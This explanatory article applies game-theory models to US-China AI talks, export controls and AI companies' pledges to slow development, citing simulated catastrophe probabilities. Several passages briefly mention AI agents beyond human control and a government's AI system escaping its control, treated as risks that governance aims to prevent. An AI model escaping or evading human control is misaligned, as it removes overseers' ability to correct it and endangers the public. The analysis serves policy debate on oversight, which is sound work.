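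China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that Beijing was ready to continue exchanges through an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The same article reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had suggested that later talks could produce protocols for critical threats, such as AI agents beyond anyone's control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

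Bessent set out the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as expecting the countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, try to prevent misunderstandings, and warn each other promptly about serious incidents. According to Mint, he cautioned that neither side should have illusions about their differences over AI.

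Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

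In the theory's terms, these steps supply mostly messages:

| Step | Messages | Monitoring | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue and incident channel** | Talks and warnings | None announced | None announced |
| **Sharing of testing practices** | Information about danger | None announced | None announced |
| **Human control of military action** | Spoken commitment | None announced | On military use, not development |
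| **"Joint guardrails"** | Announcement | Unspecified | Unspecified |

An incident channel can still help prevent conflict over false alarms. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a false alarm can cause lasting conflict when one side doesn't know what the other thinks it has seen. A government whose AI system escaped its control could use the channel to explain that it had not launched an attack. But a government that was secretly advancing would have no reason to report itself, so the channel can't replace inspectors. A side that caught the other in a breakout could use the channel to complain, but its leverage would still come from being able to restart its own AI development in time.

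Sharing methods for testing models might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, because both could run the same tests. It might also be a step toward matched safety research, although sharing methods doesn't show how much safety work either side is doing.

The military understanding comes closest to a limit. Each government may want human control over major attacks for its own reasons, in which case the agreement is self-enforcing. But if a commander could gain by letting AI act faster than people can, the other side would have trouble telling whether a person or an AI had made a decision. Even if both countries complied fully, they could still race to build more capable systems.

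On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions with rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported objections from two Chinese ministries. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Export controls could therefore give the leader longer to respond to a breakout. They could also give the leader a larger share of control in a race, which makes an equal pause less attractive to the follower. Controls imposed without compensation may therefore make China less willing to join an agreement.

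They may also make hardware guarantees harder to introduce. Bessent said China was buying few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could license because it was developing its own, according to the Straits Times. If that continues, a device built only into American chips would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

Neither government has treated the dialogue as a step towards a pause. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and Trump declared in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. Trump might say this even if he would accept mutual restraint, since a negotiator gains by appearing willing to walk away. But China could hardly rely on Washington to keep to a pause it says it does not want. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech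 disputes linger* reported that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Company promises to slow down

The September 2026 statements by Amodei and other AI company leaders went further on limiting the pace of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

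In these statements, each company in effect promises to slow down if the others do. If the risk of disaster is in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find both racing and pacing to be equilibria, each company would want to keep its promise as long as it trusted the others to keep theirs. At lower risks, the companies would race even if they all believed each other's promises.

Evaluators inside the companies could monitor compliance. They could notice a jump in capability before a company released a product, which would make it harder to build up a hidden lead. But they can find a breach only if the companies have agreed on a measurable limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for research. They would also need permission to alert the other companies or a regulator, so that someone could respond.

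A company that learned its rival was cheating would probably speed up again, since it would lose business by waiting. This makes the threat to speed up credible, but the response may come too late if the companies are evenly matched. The cheating company would already be ahead, as with evenly matched countries in Gan's model, and the other would have to respond before that lead became decisive.

Later warnings have not supplied the missing terms. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control over superintelligence. VOA quoted his call for researchers to depart from the "default path". Such a warning might persuade other companies that Meta takes the danger seriously, but it sets no limit on Meta's work that they could check.

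A promise among American companies also does not cover their foreign competitors. Gan's simulations suggest that the leading country has some room to slow down alone. A 12-month pause, during which the leader continues its safety research and the follower races, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's programme remains dangerous afterwards, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

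The timing of a slowdown also matters. One policy in Gan's simulations caps the monthly risk that the leader's systems create, which forces the leader to slow down late, when those systems are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up at the most dangerous stage, and the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. Spreading the delay over the whole period and putting a quarter of all computing power into safety reduces it to 41 per cent. Companies that promise to slow down only when their models become dangerous could therefore increase the total risk if foreign rivals keep racing.
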